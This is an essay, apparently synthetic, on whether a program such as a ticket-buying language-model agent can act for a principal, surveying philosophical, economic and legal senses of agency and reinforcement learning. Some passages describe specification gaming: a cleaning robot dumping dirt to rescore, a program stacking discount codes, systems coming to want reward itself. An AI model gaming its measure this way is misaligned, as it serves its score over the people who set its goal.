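# Can a machine with no desires of its own act for a principal?

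## The question and the senses of the word agent

In everyday English, an agent is a person who acts for somebody else. An estate agent sells a house for its owner, and a broker buys shares for a client. Computer scientists have used the word for programs since at least the 1990s, and companies now sell "AI agents" that handle customer enquiries, write software and book travel. Philosophers use it more widely, for anything that can act, whether for itself or for another. Because these uses overlap, readers can mistake one sense for another in a sentence such as "the agent bought the ticket for her". The difference matters because a program that acts for its user as a broker acts for a client may owe her loyalty and bind her by the bargains it makes. If the program is only a tool, the purchase is hers alone, as if she had filled in the airline's form herself.

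Suppose Ana tells a program to buy her the cheapest plane ticket it can find, and it buys one with her money. Most people would say that the program bought the ticket for her. The dispute is over whether this is literally true or a figure of speech, as when we say that a car refuses to start.

The program could be very simple. It might fetch a list of fares, sort them by price and send Ana's card details to the cheapest seller. The standard its designer chose for scoring its results (the lower the price, the better) is then its performance measure.

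Today the program would more likely be a language-model agent. A language model takes in text and produces a continuation of it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes the newer AI agents as large general-purpose models of this kind with added software, or scaffolding, for reasoning, memory and the use of tools. In Ana's case, the scaffolding gives the model her instruction and a list of tools, such as a flight search and a payment form. The model produces text that names a tool and the details to enter. The scaffolding runs the tool and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. This repeats until the model reports a purchase or the scaffolding stops it. The goal comes from Ana's instruction, and nobody has written "lowest price" into the program as a number to maximise. The model tends to follow instructions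 like hers because of its training, during which developers score its outputs and adjust it towards higher scores. The description "a machine that only maximises a programmed measure" therefore fits the fare-sorting program well, but how well it fits the language-model agent is an open question.

### Four senses of "agent"

Philosophers use "agent" to mean a being with the capacity to act, as the entry *Agency* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it. According to the entry, anything that causes a change acts in a very broad sense, as acid acts on metal, but the usual sense is narrower and centres on intentional action. If you turn on a light and unknowingly alert a burglar, alerting him is still something you did, because it is the same event as turning on the light, which you did intentionally. On the standard theory, an action is intentional when desires, beliefs and intentions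 cause it in the right way. "Actor" is a clearer word for an agent in this sense. Ana is an actor when she types her instruction. The program is not an actor merely because its output led to a purchase, since a landslide also has consequences.

The sense of "agent" used in AI comes largely from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995. Its chapter "Intelligent Agents" defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through actuators, the parts that produce effects. A program senses by receiving keystrokes and network data, and acts by writing files or sending data. For every possible history of inputs, a *rational* agent selects the action expected to score best on its performance measure, given that history and any knowledge its makers built in.

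Typically the designer picks the measure, and the machine does what the measure rewards, even if the designer intended something else. Russell and Norvig give the example of a cleaning robot scored by the amount of dirt it picks up, which can score highly by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. A ticket program scored on price alone could likewise book Ana a trip home that includes two nights on airport benches. Russell and Norvig offer their definition as a tool for analysing systems, not as a way of dividing the world into agents and everything else. They remark that one could describe a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4", but that this would hardly help anyone understand calculators.

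AI researchers do not all agree on whose goals an agent pursues. In two of the seven definitions that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel collect, Franklin and Graesser (1997) say that an autonomous agent pursues "its own agenda", while Wooldridge (1999) says that agents act to meet their "design objectives". The two phrases could describe the same ticket program, or they could distinguish a machine that has its own goals from one that doesn't.

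In economics, an agent always acts for someone else. Ross (1973), in *The Economic Theory of Agency*, defines an agency relationship as one in which one party "acts for, on behalf of, or as representative for" another, the principal, in some range of decisions. He assumes that each party maximises its own utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes by how much that party prefers them. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define the relationship as a contract in which the principal engages another person to perform a service and delegates some decisions to that person. They add that if both maximise their own utility, there is good reason to expect that the agent will not always serve the principal's best interests. For instance, a human travel agent on commission has a reason to steer Ana towards a more expensive ticket.

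Lawyers in common-law countries use the word more strictly. DeMott and Tan (2025) describe agency as a consensual relationship in which the agent, subject to the principal's right of control, has power to affect the principal's legal relations. If Ana's travel agent signs for a ticket, Ana has a contract with the airline. The relationship is also fiduciary, meaning that the agent owes the principal loyalty. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) includes both this duty and mutual assent in its definition. DeMott, in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, warns that other disciplines use the term differently. Economists apply it to many relationships in which one person affects another's interests without legally representing them. Philosophers, she notes, ascribe agency to a subject to whom one can attribute purposes and desires. This philosophical sense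 includes desire, which is one reason people find it natural to deny that a machine could be an agent.

A thermostat shows how much these senses differ. It has a sensor, a switch for an actuator, and an obvious performance measure, which is how long the room stays near the chosen temperature. *Intelligent agents*, Roli's version of the lecture slides that accompany Russell and Norvig's book, lists thermostats as agents alongside humans and robots. To show that the thermostat is also an actor, one would have to argue that closing its switch is something it does and not merely something that happens in it. The householder has not engaged it under a contract, and it has no preferences about outcomes that could conflict with the householder's. It has not assented to anything, and it owes nobody loyalty. Someone could still argue that it meets one of these other definitions, but the argument would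 have to go beyond the textbook definition.

The same goes for Ana's program. Its makers may rightly call it an agent in Russell and Norvig's sense, but that does not show that it is an actor, still less Ana's agent. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, a report by Facal (2026) on a symposium held by the Canadian research consortium IVADO, describes how people in public and sometimes scientific discussion slip from the computational sense to the philosophical one, attributing choices and intentions to AI systems in the process.

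### The argument from desire

One argument that the program did not act for Ana starts from what it takes to act at all.

1. Whatever acts has desires of its own.
2. A machine that only maximises a programmed performance measure has no desires of its own.
3. Whatever acts for a principal acts.
4. Therefore such a machine does not act for a principal.

The argument is valid. Its premises are that whatever acts has desires of its own, that the machine has none, and that whatever acts for a principal acts. If the machine acted for a principal, it would act, and so it would have desires of its own, which contradicts the second premise. So if all three premises are true, the machine does not act for a principal.

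The proof works only if each word keeps one meaning throughout. "Desire" is the most likely to shift, since philosophers of action often use it for any state that inclines someone towards an action, including a sense of duty, while in ordinary talk a desire is a want that someone feels or cares about. If acting requires desire only in the philosophers' wide sense, and the machine lacks it only in the narrower ordinary sense, the proof does not show that the machine cannot act.

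The premises also imply more than the stated conclusion. If everything that acts has desires, and the machine has none, then the machine does not act at all. On this view, Ana used the program to buy the ticket.

Anyone who thinks something can act without having desires needs another way to tell an action from a mere event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a school that traces agency to a power to start an action spontaneously, without any reason or prior intention. It also discusses a "minimal agency" that may not need mental representations. At the IVADO symposium, the philosopher Jeff Sebo proposed three levels: minimal agency, which requires goal-directed and adaptive behaviour; intentional agency, which adds beliefs, desires and intentions; and rational agency, which adds reflection on them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also do not require AI agents to have mental states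 analogous to a human's. Anyone who takes this view has to say where agency stops, since an account broad enough to include the fare-sorting program may also include the thermostat.

Anyone who denies that the machine lacks desires of its own must hold that the program, in some literal sense, wanted a cheap ticket. This is fairly easy to say on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view, which is that it is appropriate to ascribe mental states to a thing whenever doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Most defenders of the standard theory also require internal states with the right content. The desires must also be the program's own. According to Facal, Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre argued at the same symposium that agency in the philosophical sense includes pursuing one's own ends, and that the goals of AI systems are still externally assigned. Sebo cautioned against holding machines to a stricter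 standard than people, whom biology and upbringing also shape. Anyone who credits the program with its own desires has to take something like Sebo's side. A different reply does not dispute the premise but denies that Ana's program *only* maximises a measure. The argument would then not apply to the program, but this would not show that the program wants anything.

Few people would deny that whatever acts for a principal acts, since the first phrase contains the second. But "acts for" can also be read as an idiom. We might say that a standing order at the bank acts for a tenant when it pays his rent, meaning only that its results count as his. The program could act for Ana in that sense without being an actor, but then there would be little reason to compare it with a broker.

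In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle object to the terms of this discussion. Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to one another and to machines in social interaction, not a property that an individual thing has or lacks. The attribution can change with the observer and the legal setting. If they are right, whether the program acts depends entirely on how people treat it, and it could be an agent to Ana and only a booking system to the airline. They also point out that a company can benefit from the attribution by shifting blame for a bad outcome onto the "agent" it sold.

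### The argument from loyalty

Another argument allows, at least for the sake of discussion, that the machine acts. It turns on what acting *for* someone involves.

1. To act for a principal is to accept a role and, in that role, to put the principal's interests before one's own.
2. Only something with interests or desires can do that.
3. The machine has neither.
4. Therefore the machine does not act for a principal.

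A human travel agent who passes over a ticket that would have earned her a bigger commission puts Ana's interests before her own. The program gives up nothing when it passes over the same ticket, because a commission would not benefit it. This argument is valid for the same reason as the previous one. In both, the premises are that acting for a principal requires something that in turn requires interests or desires, and that the machine has neither. The first premise is best read as a claim about what the role demands, since a broker who cheats a client is still that client's broker.

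The premise about the machine is stronger here than in the argument from desire, because something can have interests without wanting anything. A patient in a coma, for example, has an interest in good nursing. Anyone making the argument must therefore show that the machine lacks both desires and interests.

Anyone who rejects the account of acting for a principal must hold that one can do it without acceptance, or without any duty to put the principal first. In *Acting on Behalf of Another* (2022), Edlich and Vandieken give a reason to separate acting for a principal from loyalty. They argue that acting for a person's *sake* depends on one's motive, whereas acting on her *behalf* depends on whether the claims, duties or powers one acts on derive from hers. One can therefore act on someone's behalf without caring about her, and even against her interests. The economists' definitions do not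 require devotion either. But anyone who takes this view is no longer using "agent" in the lawyer's sense, because DeMott treats the fiduciary character of the relationship as essential to it. The program might be Ana's agent in a weaker sense, but she could not conclude from this that it owes her what a broker would.

One might instead keep the requirement of loyalty but deny that only a thing with interests or desires can meet it. Loyalty would then have to be a pattern of conduct. On this view, a program that reliably picks what is best for Ana puts her interests first because it has none of its own to put ahead of them. It is harder to explain how a thing with no will could meet the other requirement, accepting the role, or what would have counted as refusing it.

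Finally, one might hold that the machine does have interests or desires, meaning that things can go well or badly for it or that it wants something. These could conflict with Ana's interests, so the economists' worry about the self-interested agent would apply to it directly.

If the machine has desires of its own, both arguments fail, but that would not show that it acted for Ana. Someone who grants that the machine has no desires or interests but still holds that it literally acted for her has to find a false premise in each argument.

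## Whether acting requires desires

The argument from desire begins with the claim that whatever acts has desires of its own. The claim gets much of its standing from the theory of action in Donald Davidson's 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001) reprints the essay with an introduction in which he says where he later changed his mind.

### Davidson's belief and pro-attitude

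Davidson argues that a person's reason explains what she did by showing what appealed to her about it. Ana, for example, may have bought a ticket because it would get her home by Friday. Saying only that buying it appealed to her would not explain why she did it. So anyone who acts for a reason, Davidson argues, has a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind, which he calls a pro-attitude, and believes that the action in question is of that kind. He calls the attitude and belief together a primary reason. Ana favours whatever would get her home by Friday, and she believes that buying this ticket would.

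Davidson defines pro-attitudes very broadly, including urges, moral views, aesthetic principles, social conventions and private goals, as long as they are a person's attitudes towards actions of some kind. A pro-attitude can last a lifetime or be a passing fancy. The person need not judge the action worth doing. A man might have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint and never think it a good idea, even as he gives in. Davidson also finds it natural enough to treat wanting as a general category that includes all the other pro-attitudes, even a sense of duty. In this broad sense, anyone who does something intentionally wanted to do it, even if there is nothing more to say about why.

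A belief and an attitude explain an action only under some description of it. If Ana buys the last cheap seat and so raises the fare for the next customer, her wish to get home explains her action as buying a ticket but not as raising the fare, which she never considered.

So far the pair shows only that the purchase made sense from Ana's point of view. A person can have a reason to do something and do it, but for a different reason. Suppose Ana wants to see her mother and to miss a meeting on Monday, and the ticket would let her do both. She might have bought it only to miss the meeting. Davidson's explanation is that, of the two wishes, only the wish to miss the meeting caused the purchase.

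Many philosophers at the time denied that reasons are causes. A. I. Melden held that we can explain why a driver raised his arm by describing the circumstances in which raising it counts as signalling. Davidson answers that we learn from those circumstances only that the driver signals *if* he raises his arm, and we still don't know why he raised it.

The theory supports the premise less than it seems to, even though it implies that everything that acts intentionally has a pro-attitude. Davidson was explaining what people do, and he admits in his introduction that he never found the general analysis of agency that he looked for in a later essay. Longin (2020) notes in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence* that Davidson first thought he could reduce intentions to beliefs and desires, but later thought he could not. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* describes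 versions of the causal theory that replace the belief-desire pair with a single state of intention, or a plan, as the cause of the action. A philosopher can therefore hold that mental causes distinguish actions from mere events without holding that a desire is always one of those causes.

### Direction of fit

Smith (1987), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*, defends the claim that a belief never moves anyone to act without a desire. The theory takes its name from David Hume, who held that reason alone cannot motivate. Smith starts from a contrast between beliefs and desires that philosophers often illustrate with a story of Elizabeth Anscombe's. A man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the man's purchases don't match his list, the mistake is in what he bought. If they don't match the detective's record, the mistake is in the record. Beliefs are like the record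 because they ought to fit the world, while desires are like the list because the person who has them tries to make the world fit them.

In outline, Smith's argument runs as follows.

1. To have a reason that motivates you is, among other things, to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. A state that the world must fit is a desire.
4. Therefore a reason that motivates you always includes a desire.

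Smith replaces the metaphor "must fit" with a claim about dispositions. Roughly, a belief that something is so tends to disappear when you perceive that it is not so, while a desire that it be so tends to persist and disposes you to bring it about. Suppose Ana believes she has a seat on Friday's flight, and then the airline writes that it has cancelled her booking. She stops believing she has a seat but still wants one, so she goes back to the airline's website.

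The third step is the weakest, since hopes and wishes also aim at a change in the world and are not obviously desires. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Smith anticipates this objection and restates the theory in terms of pro-attitudes, a term he borrows from Davidson. This repairs the argument but weakens its conclusion to the claim that action requires a pro-attitude. PhilPapers' *Desire and Motivation*, a short guide to the literature, calls the philosophers' wide sense of "desire" fairly technical. In that sense, the Humean theory is close to true by definition.

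Philip Pettit raised a different objection in his reply to Smith, *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987). He agreed that Smith's paper clarified the debate but denied that it identified the central issue or settled it in the Humeans' favour. Other critics doubt that any single conception of fit works at every step of Smith's argument.

### Duty and motivated desires

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel accepts that we can credit a desire to anyone who acts intentionally, but he questions what that proves. Some desires, such as hunger, simply come over us, while we form others for reasons. Nagel calls the second kind motivated. For example, a man may want to go to the shop because he is hungry and his fridge is empty. When someone pursues a goal for a reason, we can say that he wants it merely because he is pursuing it. The same reason produced both the action and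 the desire, so the desire need not have contributed to the action.

This is a problem for the argument from desire. If we credit some desires to a thing only because it acted, we cannot check for those desires to find out whether it acted. To know that Ana's program lacked even a motivated desire for a cheap ticket, we would already have to know that the program did not act when it bought the ticket. Using that lack as evidence that it did not act would therefore assume the conclusion.

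Other philosophers hold that people can act without desire in the ordinary sense. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), describes an everyday desire as a kind of insistent attention. Someone who wants a new coat in this sense keeps thinking about it, and its good points keep striking her as reasons to buy it. Ana may feel nothing like this about her tax return. She fills it in because she judges that she has to, and on Scanlon's view a judgement about reasons can be enough to move her. Jonathan Dancy goes further in *Practical Reality* (2000). He takes desiring to be the state of being motivated, so a desire cannot be what motivates someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a related position on which actions can start from "true desires" but also from other states, such as the judgement that something is good or obligatory.

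Humeans can reply that Davidson counted the sense of duty as a pro-attitude from the beginning. In one of his examples, a man called James goes to church to please his mother. We can't tell without knowing more about him whether he enjoys pleasing her or thinks it his duty, but in both cases he has a pro-attitude towards pleasing her. This reply works against anyone who offers duty as a counterexample to the claim about pro-attitudes. It does not refute Scanlon or Dancy, who ask whether a judgement can motivate by itself or needs some further state. That question hardly matters for the machine, because on either view something can act out of duty without wanting anything in the sense in which Ana wants to go home.

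### A broad and a narrow reading

The premise that whatever acts has desires of its own can be read in two ways. Read broadly, it means that whatever acts has some pro-attitude. This is plausible, because if nothing in a thing favours one outcome over another, it is hard to see how its movements could be more than events that happen in it. But then the second premise, that the machine has no desires of its own, must mean that it has no pro-attitudes at all, which is far from obvious. Suppose Ana's language-model agent finds that the cheapest seller's payment page is out of order, waits, tries again and then moves on to the next seller. Something in the system keeps it at the task as circumstances change. Whether that is a pro-attitude depends on what a desire is, and pointing out that the program feels nothing is not enough to rule it out.

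The broad reading still requires beliefs, because Davidson pairs pro-attitudes with them. A thermostat has a state that makes it close a switch, but it has no belief that closing the switch will warm the room. Longin argues that on Davidson's account no AI system of the time was an actor, because any content its states had came from its developers or from observers. This is a serious reason to deny that machines act, but it concerns what machines can represent, not whether they care about anything.

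Read narrowly, the first premise means that whatever acts has wants that it feels or cares about. The second premise is then easy to believe, at least of the fare-sorting program, but the first is open to doubt. Cases of duty are not enough to refute it. Ana may fill in her tax return without wanting to, but she still has desires, because she wants plenty of other things. Scanlon and Dancy challenge the usual *reason* for accepting the narrow premise, namely that each action comes from a desire. Refuting the premise itself would require an example of something that acts but never has any want that it feels or cares about.

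Humans have wants in both the broad and the narrow sense, so a reader can easily switch from the broad sense in the first premise to the narrow sense in the second without noticing.

### Candidates for agency without desire

In *Interrogating artificial agency* (January 2025), Wong explains why philosophers have so seldom looked for actors of this kind. Philosophers of action usually try to distinguish what an agent does, such as kicking a ball, from what merely happens to it, such as its knee jerking under a doctor's hammer. Whether a given system can act at all is a different problem. Nobody doubts that healthy human adults can act, so philosophers went straight to the first problem and developed theories to fit those adults. Wong calls it chauvinistic to turn those theories into conditions on agency as such. A Davidsonian does something similar in moving from "people act on beliefs and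 pro-attitudes" to "whatever acts has desires".

Wong distinguishes two ways of settling whether a system can act. The first is to study how clear cases of agents work inside and ask whether the new system shares what matters in that design. The second is to judge the system by its behaviour alone, as a biologist might with an unknown species. Much of the disagreement over machines comes from this difference in method. A language-model agent that recovers from a failed payment looks very much like it is acting, but people who ask what is inside it find no faculty that they recognise from the human case.

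The spider is the most familiar candidate for an actor without desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1978 that a spider walking across a table directly controls the movements of its legs, and that such purposeful behaviour is a low-level kind of active doing. Frankfurt contrasts this with a spider whose legs a boy moves by pulling on strings. The second spider is not walking, though its legs may trace the same path, because it does not guide them. Guidance of this kind does not involve reasons, and it does not require interfering in the movement. A driver coasting downhill guides the car by keeping a hand on the wheel, ready to correct it if it drifts.

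Guidance by some mechanism is not enough to make a movement an action. A mechanism in the eye narrows the pupil in bright light, but we don't say that the person narrowed it. Frankfurt's account therefore depends on a distinction between what the animal guides and what some part of it regulates. A sceptic about machines can ask whether Ana's program guides its own behaviour or some part of it only regulates that behaviour.

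Davidson's defenders may also reply that spiders do have intentions. *Mind and Reality*, a lecture course in philosophy, asks students whether we are sure that they don't, and points to research on spider cognition. If they do, Frankfurt's example is no objection to a theory on which intentions cause actions. But it would still count against the narrow premise, unless spiders also feel or care about what they pursue.

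In 2009, Tyler Burge tried to identify where agency begins among simpler organisms. He holds that primitive agency belongs to whole organisms whose central capacities coordinate their behaviour. One of his examples is the swimming of a paramecium, a single-celled organism that beats its cilia to move. Wong notes that such primitive actions need not involve reason or even a mind. Burge therefore does not require even a broad pro-attitude for agency. However, his examples are all living things, so he gives no direct support to the claim that a program can act.

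Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed a minimal definition of agency that machines could meet more easily. According to Longin's summary, an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings without an observer's help, initiate changes in its interactions with them, and regulate those interactions by norms or goals that it generates itself. A living cell meets these conditions. Barandiaran and his colleagues doubted that artificial systems do, but Longin thinks that all AI systems do.

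Longin's argument is good on the second condition but poor on the third. He writes that AI systems trivially have the required norms, since people program them to minimise an error or maximise a reward. But his own condition requires the norms to come from the system, and a programmed error measure comes from the programmer. Longin also finds the definition too loose to be of much use, because it puts a humanoid robot and a diagnostic program in the same class. He would prefer a scale of kinds of agency between the minimal notion and Davidson's.

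### How much is too little?

Luciano Floridi's account of agency is the least demanding. He and J. W. Sanders define an agent as any system that starts a transformation in its environment or exerts power on it, and they accept that this definition does not distinguish a person from an earthquake. Floridi has since argued that systems like ChatGPT are agents without intelligence, which act successfully but understand nothing.

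If this is right, Ana's program acted, and so did the payment form. Van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, objects that "agent" would then mean no more than "cause". Jan and the earthquake both change things around them, but only Jan has some control over how. The objection seems right, and it matters here because people who ask whether the program acted for Ana are not asking whether it had effects. Van Lier also argued, in 2023, that a language model produces meaningful text only together with a user who writes the prompts and checks the results, so the true agent is the pair. This objection is less convincing now, because Ana's program receives one instruction and then carries on through many steps without her. One can still call Ana and the program a pair, but she understands and supervises much less of what it does than the user van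 Lier describes.

Van Lier wants a narrower notion than Floridi's, on which agents are things that something can be "up to", but she does not support the premise that acting requires desires. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024), she and Muñoz-Gil discuss a 2021 paper in which Swanepoel holds a view close to this premise, that agents do things with intent and that intent requires mental states like beliefs and desires. They reject this view because it would exclude most animals as well as machines. They say it is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair.

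In van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's model, what an agent does depends on its environment, the behaviours available to it, and what it has itself learned and achieved over time. Its actions change these factors in turn. An agent need not be alive or conscious. They judged that the language models of 2024 did not meet this standard, and suggested that a model with a lasting memory and access to tools might come closer. Commercial agents now have both, but may still not meet the standard, because van Lier and Muñoz-Gil also require an agent's behaviour to be authentic, meaning that it develops from the agent's own history and nobody else has prescribed it.

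In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung doubts that a single line separates agents from non-agents. He describes agency along five dimensions, and one system can score higher than another on some and lower on others. The table lists the dimensions as Dung describes them and gives estimates for Ana's two programs, made for this report using his criteria.

| Dimension | What raises it | Fare-sorting program | Language-model agent |
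|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states in many situations and despite disturbance | Very low: it sorts once, pays and stops | Higher, if it finds another way when a site fails |
| Autonomy | Starting to behave unprompted; learning instead of relying on built-in knowledge | Very low: Ana starts it and a designer wrote its rule | Mixed: it waits for her, but it learned most of what it can do |
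| Efficacy | Affecting the world without help from a person | Fairly high: it pays the seller | Fairly high, unless Ana has to confirm the payment |
| Planning | A learned ability to take steps whose value lies in later ones | None | Some, over the length of a booking |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons; beliefs and reflection on one's reasons would be enough | None | In dispute |

On the first dimension, Dung uses "goal", "preference" and "want" almost interchangeably, in a deliberately minimal sense. Following Dennett, he counts a system as having goals if attributing goals to it is useful for predicting its behavior. A bacterium that avoids poison and a chess program both meet this test, but a pocket calculator does not. Nearly everything we would call an actor has wants in this sense, so the premise that acting requires desires is true, but many machines have desires too. A higher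 grade of goal-directedness requires the system to evaluate outcomes and choose between them on that basis.

The fifth dimension is closest to Davidson's view. Dung proposes that something acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons, endorsing or revising them. He does not require it to feel anything. He admits that this is controversial and that whether acting intentionally requires consciousness remains an open question.

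Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, a working paper that they updated in July 2026, also give up on a single scale. They list seven capacities:

- representing the world and the available options
- having or acquiring goals
- forming expectations of value
- making decisions
- planning
- learning
- doing all this without outside control

On Chai and Railton's account, affect appears only in more sophisticated agents. A sponge larva has a rudimentary nervous system and cannot plan, but it swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place on the reef to settle. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room and checks for dust has similarly limited abilities. Chai and Railton see little reason not to call either an agent, provided we keep its limits in mind. They contrast both with a grain of sand in a current, which may move in the same pattern but doesn't use anything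 it has learned or sensed to get anywhere. This is a better minimum standard for agency than Floridi's because it excludes earthquakes. It also doesn't require felt desires, assuming that sponge larvae have none.

All these accounts are limited as evidence against the narrow premise, because each rests on a choice about what to call acting. Someone who thinks that only a being with cares can act will say that the larva and the vacuum cleaner only *behave*, and that Chai and Railton have described an interesting kind of behaviour. The reply is that the accounts explain something, such as why the larva ends up on the reef and the sand grain doesn't, and that requiring felt desire adds nothing to the explanation, so anyone who wants to add that requirement has to justify it.

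### Vulcans, Weather Watchers and companies

Some philosophers have imagined minds in which wanting, feeling and acting do not all occur together. In *Reality+* (2022), David Chalmers describes an extreme version of the Vulcans in *Star Trek*. They are conscious, perceive and think, but nothing ever feels good or bad to them. He supposes they may still have serious goals, such as advancing science or helping the people around them.

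A Vulcan who books a flight to a scientific conference surely acts. If so, action does not require felt desire. The narrow premise covers wants that the owner cares about *or* feels, so it could survive in a weaker form if the Vulcan cares about science without feeling anything about it. But then caring has to consist in something other than feeling, perhaps in holding to a goal and judging it worthwhile. To show that a machine doesn't care, one would then have to show that it cannot hold to a goal or judge one worthwhile, not just that it feels nothing. One could instead say that the Vulcan acts because it is conscious, but consciousness is not desire, so that would be a new argument. The example may also mislead us, because perhaps a creature for which nothing was ever good or bad would have no idea what to aim at, and we are tacitly attributing our own motives to the Vulcan when we imagine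 it booking the flight.

Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers, from *Mental Reality* (1994), are the reverse case, because they have desires but do not act. They are rooted to the ground, and they have thoughts, feelings and desires about the local weather. They have no bodies to act with, and Strawson adds that they are not even *disposed* to behave in any way. Their case is consistent with the claim that whatever acts has desires, but it bears on Smith's argument for that claim, which takes a desire to be a disposition to bring something about. If the Weather Watchers really want sunshine, a desire must be something else, and Smith's argument shows only that whatever acts has such dispositions, which need not be desires in Strawson's sense.

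A Humean can say that Strawson's Weather Watchers merely hope or wish and don't want anything, or can compare them to a patient with locked-in syndrome, who would act if her body allowed it. The comparison fails for Strawson's version of the story, because he stipulates that the Weather Watchers have no such disposition to act. People's intuitions differ on whether it makes sense to speak of a desire with no tendency to show itself in action.

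In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit hold that an agent needs states that represent how things are, states that specify how things should be, and the capacity to act on both. Their first illustration is a small robot that moves around a table and sets fallen cylinders upright. They argue that a well-organised group, such as a company, can meet the same conditions, and that its attitudes are not simply those of most of its members.

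Three airline directors agree that their company should open a new route if, and only if, there is enough demand and the airport has a free slot. One director believes both conditions are met, another believes only that there is enough demand, and the third believes only that there is a free slot. Two of the three therefore accept each condition, but only one favours the route. If the company adopted the majority view on every question, it would hold that both conditions are met and that it should not open the route, which contradicts its own rule. To stay consistent, it has to go against most of its directors on at least one of these questions. List and Pettit conclude that the company has a point of view of its own, which we need to know to understand what it does.

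On this account a company acts and has pro-attitudes but feels nothing. Its directors and staff do have feelings, and without their wants it would do nothing, so a company is not a clean example of something that acts in a world without felt desire. It does show that the one who acts need not be the one who feels. If Ana had gone to a high-street travel agency, it would have been natural to say that the firm bought the ticket for her, though the firm has no feelings about tickets and the clerk who booked it may not have cared where she went.

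## Whether maximising a performance measure amounts to having desires

The argument from desire also relies on the premise that a machine has no desires of its own if it only maximises a programmed performance measure. One could defend this premise by saying that the machine has no desires at all, or that any desires it has are really its designer's, which is a separate question. The first defence seems obvious for a program that sorts fares but less so for some other machines, because "maximising a measure" covers several arrangements, and some look much more like wanting than others.

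### Measure, reward, value and policy

A performance measure is a standard for scoring a machine's results, and the machine does not have to contain it. Ana can judge a ticket program by how much she pays even if no part of the program keeps track of prices.

Programs that learn by reinforcement do receive a kind of score. After each output, the program gets a number, called the reward, and it adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. In *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, Haas explains that researchers design the reward to communicate what they want the system to achieve. They can design it badly. For example, someone who wants cheap tickets might reward a program for each discount code it applies, because codes are easy to count. The program might then learn to apply many codes to expensive tickets, which would earn it plenty of reward but a poor result on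 the performance measure.

Many of these programs also estimate *value*. Haas defines the value of a state or action as the future reward expected to follow from it, with later rewards counting for less. Grinding coffee beans may not be rewarding in itself, but it has value because it leads to the reward of drinking coffee. Similarly, waiting a day brings a ticket program no immediate reward, but it has value if fares tend to fall overnight. The value of waiting depends on what the program does next, since waiting is pointless if the program then fails to buy. A program's *policy* is the function that determines what it does, given what it has observed so far.

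Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes a common way of learning values, called Q-learning. After each action the program computes an error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the program's old estimate of the value of taking action a in situation s. R is the reward it has just received, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count. Suppose the reward is the negative of the price paid, so a lower price brings a higher reward, and γ is 1. The program's estimate for waiting is −300. It waits, gets no reward, and finds a fare of 200, so buying is now worth −200. The error is 0 − 200 + 300 = 100. The program raises its estimate for waiting by a fraction of this, say a tenth, to −290. If the next wait ends at a fare of 450, the error is −160 and the estimate drops to −306. The program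 thus revises its estimate of a decision according to the price that followed.

None of this requires the program to represent the measure that Ana or the designer has in mind. Butlin notes that engineers sometimes stop the learning once a system performs well enough, and the system then carries on with a fixed policy. It can keep scoring well by the measure without receiving any reward.

A program that does receive reward need not aim at it either. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, an essay on how desires relate to reinforcement learning (RL), considers systems that learn a model of the world and use it to plan. Such a system cannot check what reward a hypothetical outcome would bring, so it plans using estimates of what is worth pursuing, which it has learned from past rewards. The essay compares this to a child who learns that eating sweets predicts a certain reward signal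 in her brain. She later learns that certain neural signals predict it too, but this doesn't make her want those signals, because the thought of sweets already predicts the reward and no prediction error is left to learn from. A ticket program of this kind could likewise come to pursue cheap tickets rather than the reward used to train it, though the essay allows that some systems might come to want the reward itself.

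### Three programs that wait

Suppose the cheapest ticket costs 300 today. Tomorrow it will cost 200 with a chance of 0.7, or 450 with a chance of 0.3. Waiting costs 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 450 = 275 on average, so a program that cares only about the average price should wait. Here are three programs that do:

- The *rule* contains one instruction, to buy tomorrow. Its programmer did the sum once and left it out of the program.
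- The *planner* contains a list of tomorrow's possible fares and their chances. It works out 275, compares this with 300 and picks the lower.
- The *learner* has waited ten times before. It paid 200 seven times and 450 three times, and it compares the average of those prices, which is also 275, with 300.

If the chances are reversed, so that tomorrow's fare is 200 with a chance of 0.3 and 450 with a chance of 0.7, waiting costs 375 on average. The rule still waits. The planner keeps choosing to wait until someone enters the new chances, and then it chooses to buy today. The learner can change without anyone entering the new chances, but only after more experience. If its further waits cost 375 on average, its overall average after n of them is (2750 + 375n) / (10 + n). This first exceeds 300 when n is 4, so the learner changes after about four more waits.

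Luck affects how quickly the learner changes. Two fares of 450 in a row would raise the average to about 304 and make the learner buy at once. Under the old chances, this could also happen, with a probability of 0.09, and the learner would then stop waiting even though waiting was still better. If it learns only from its own waits, it will never discover the mistake, because it no longer waits.

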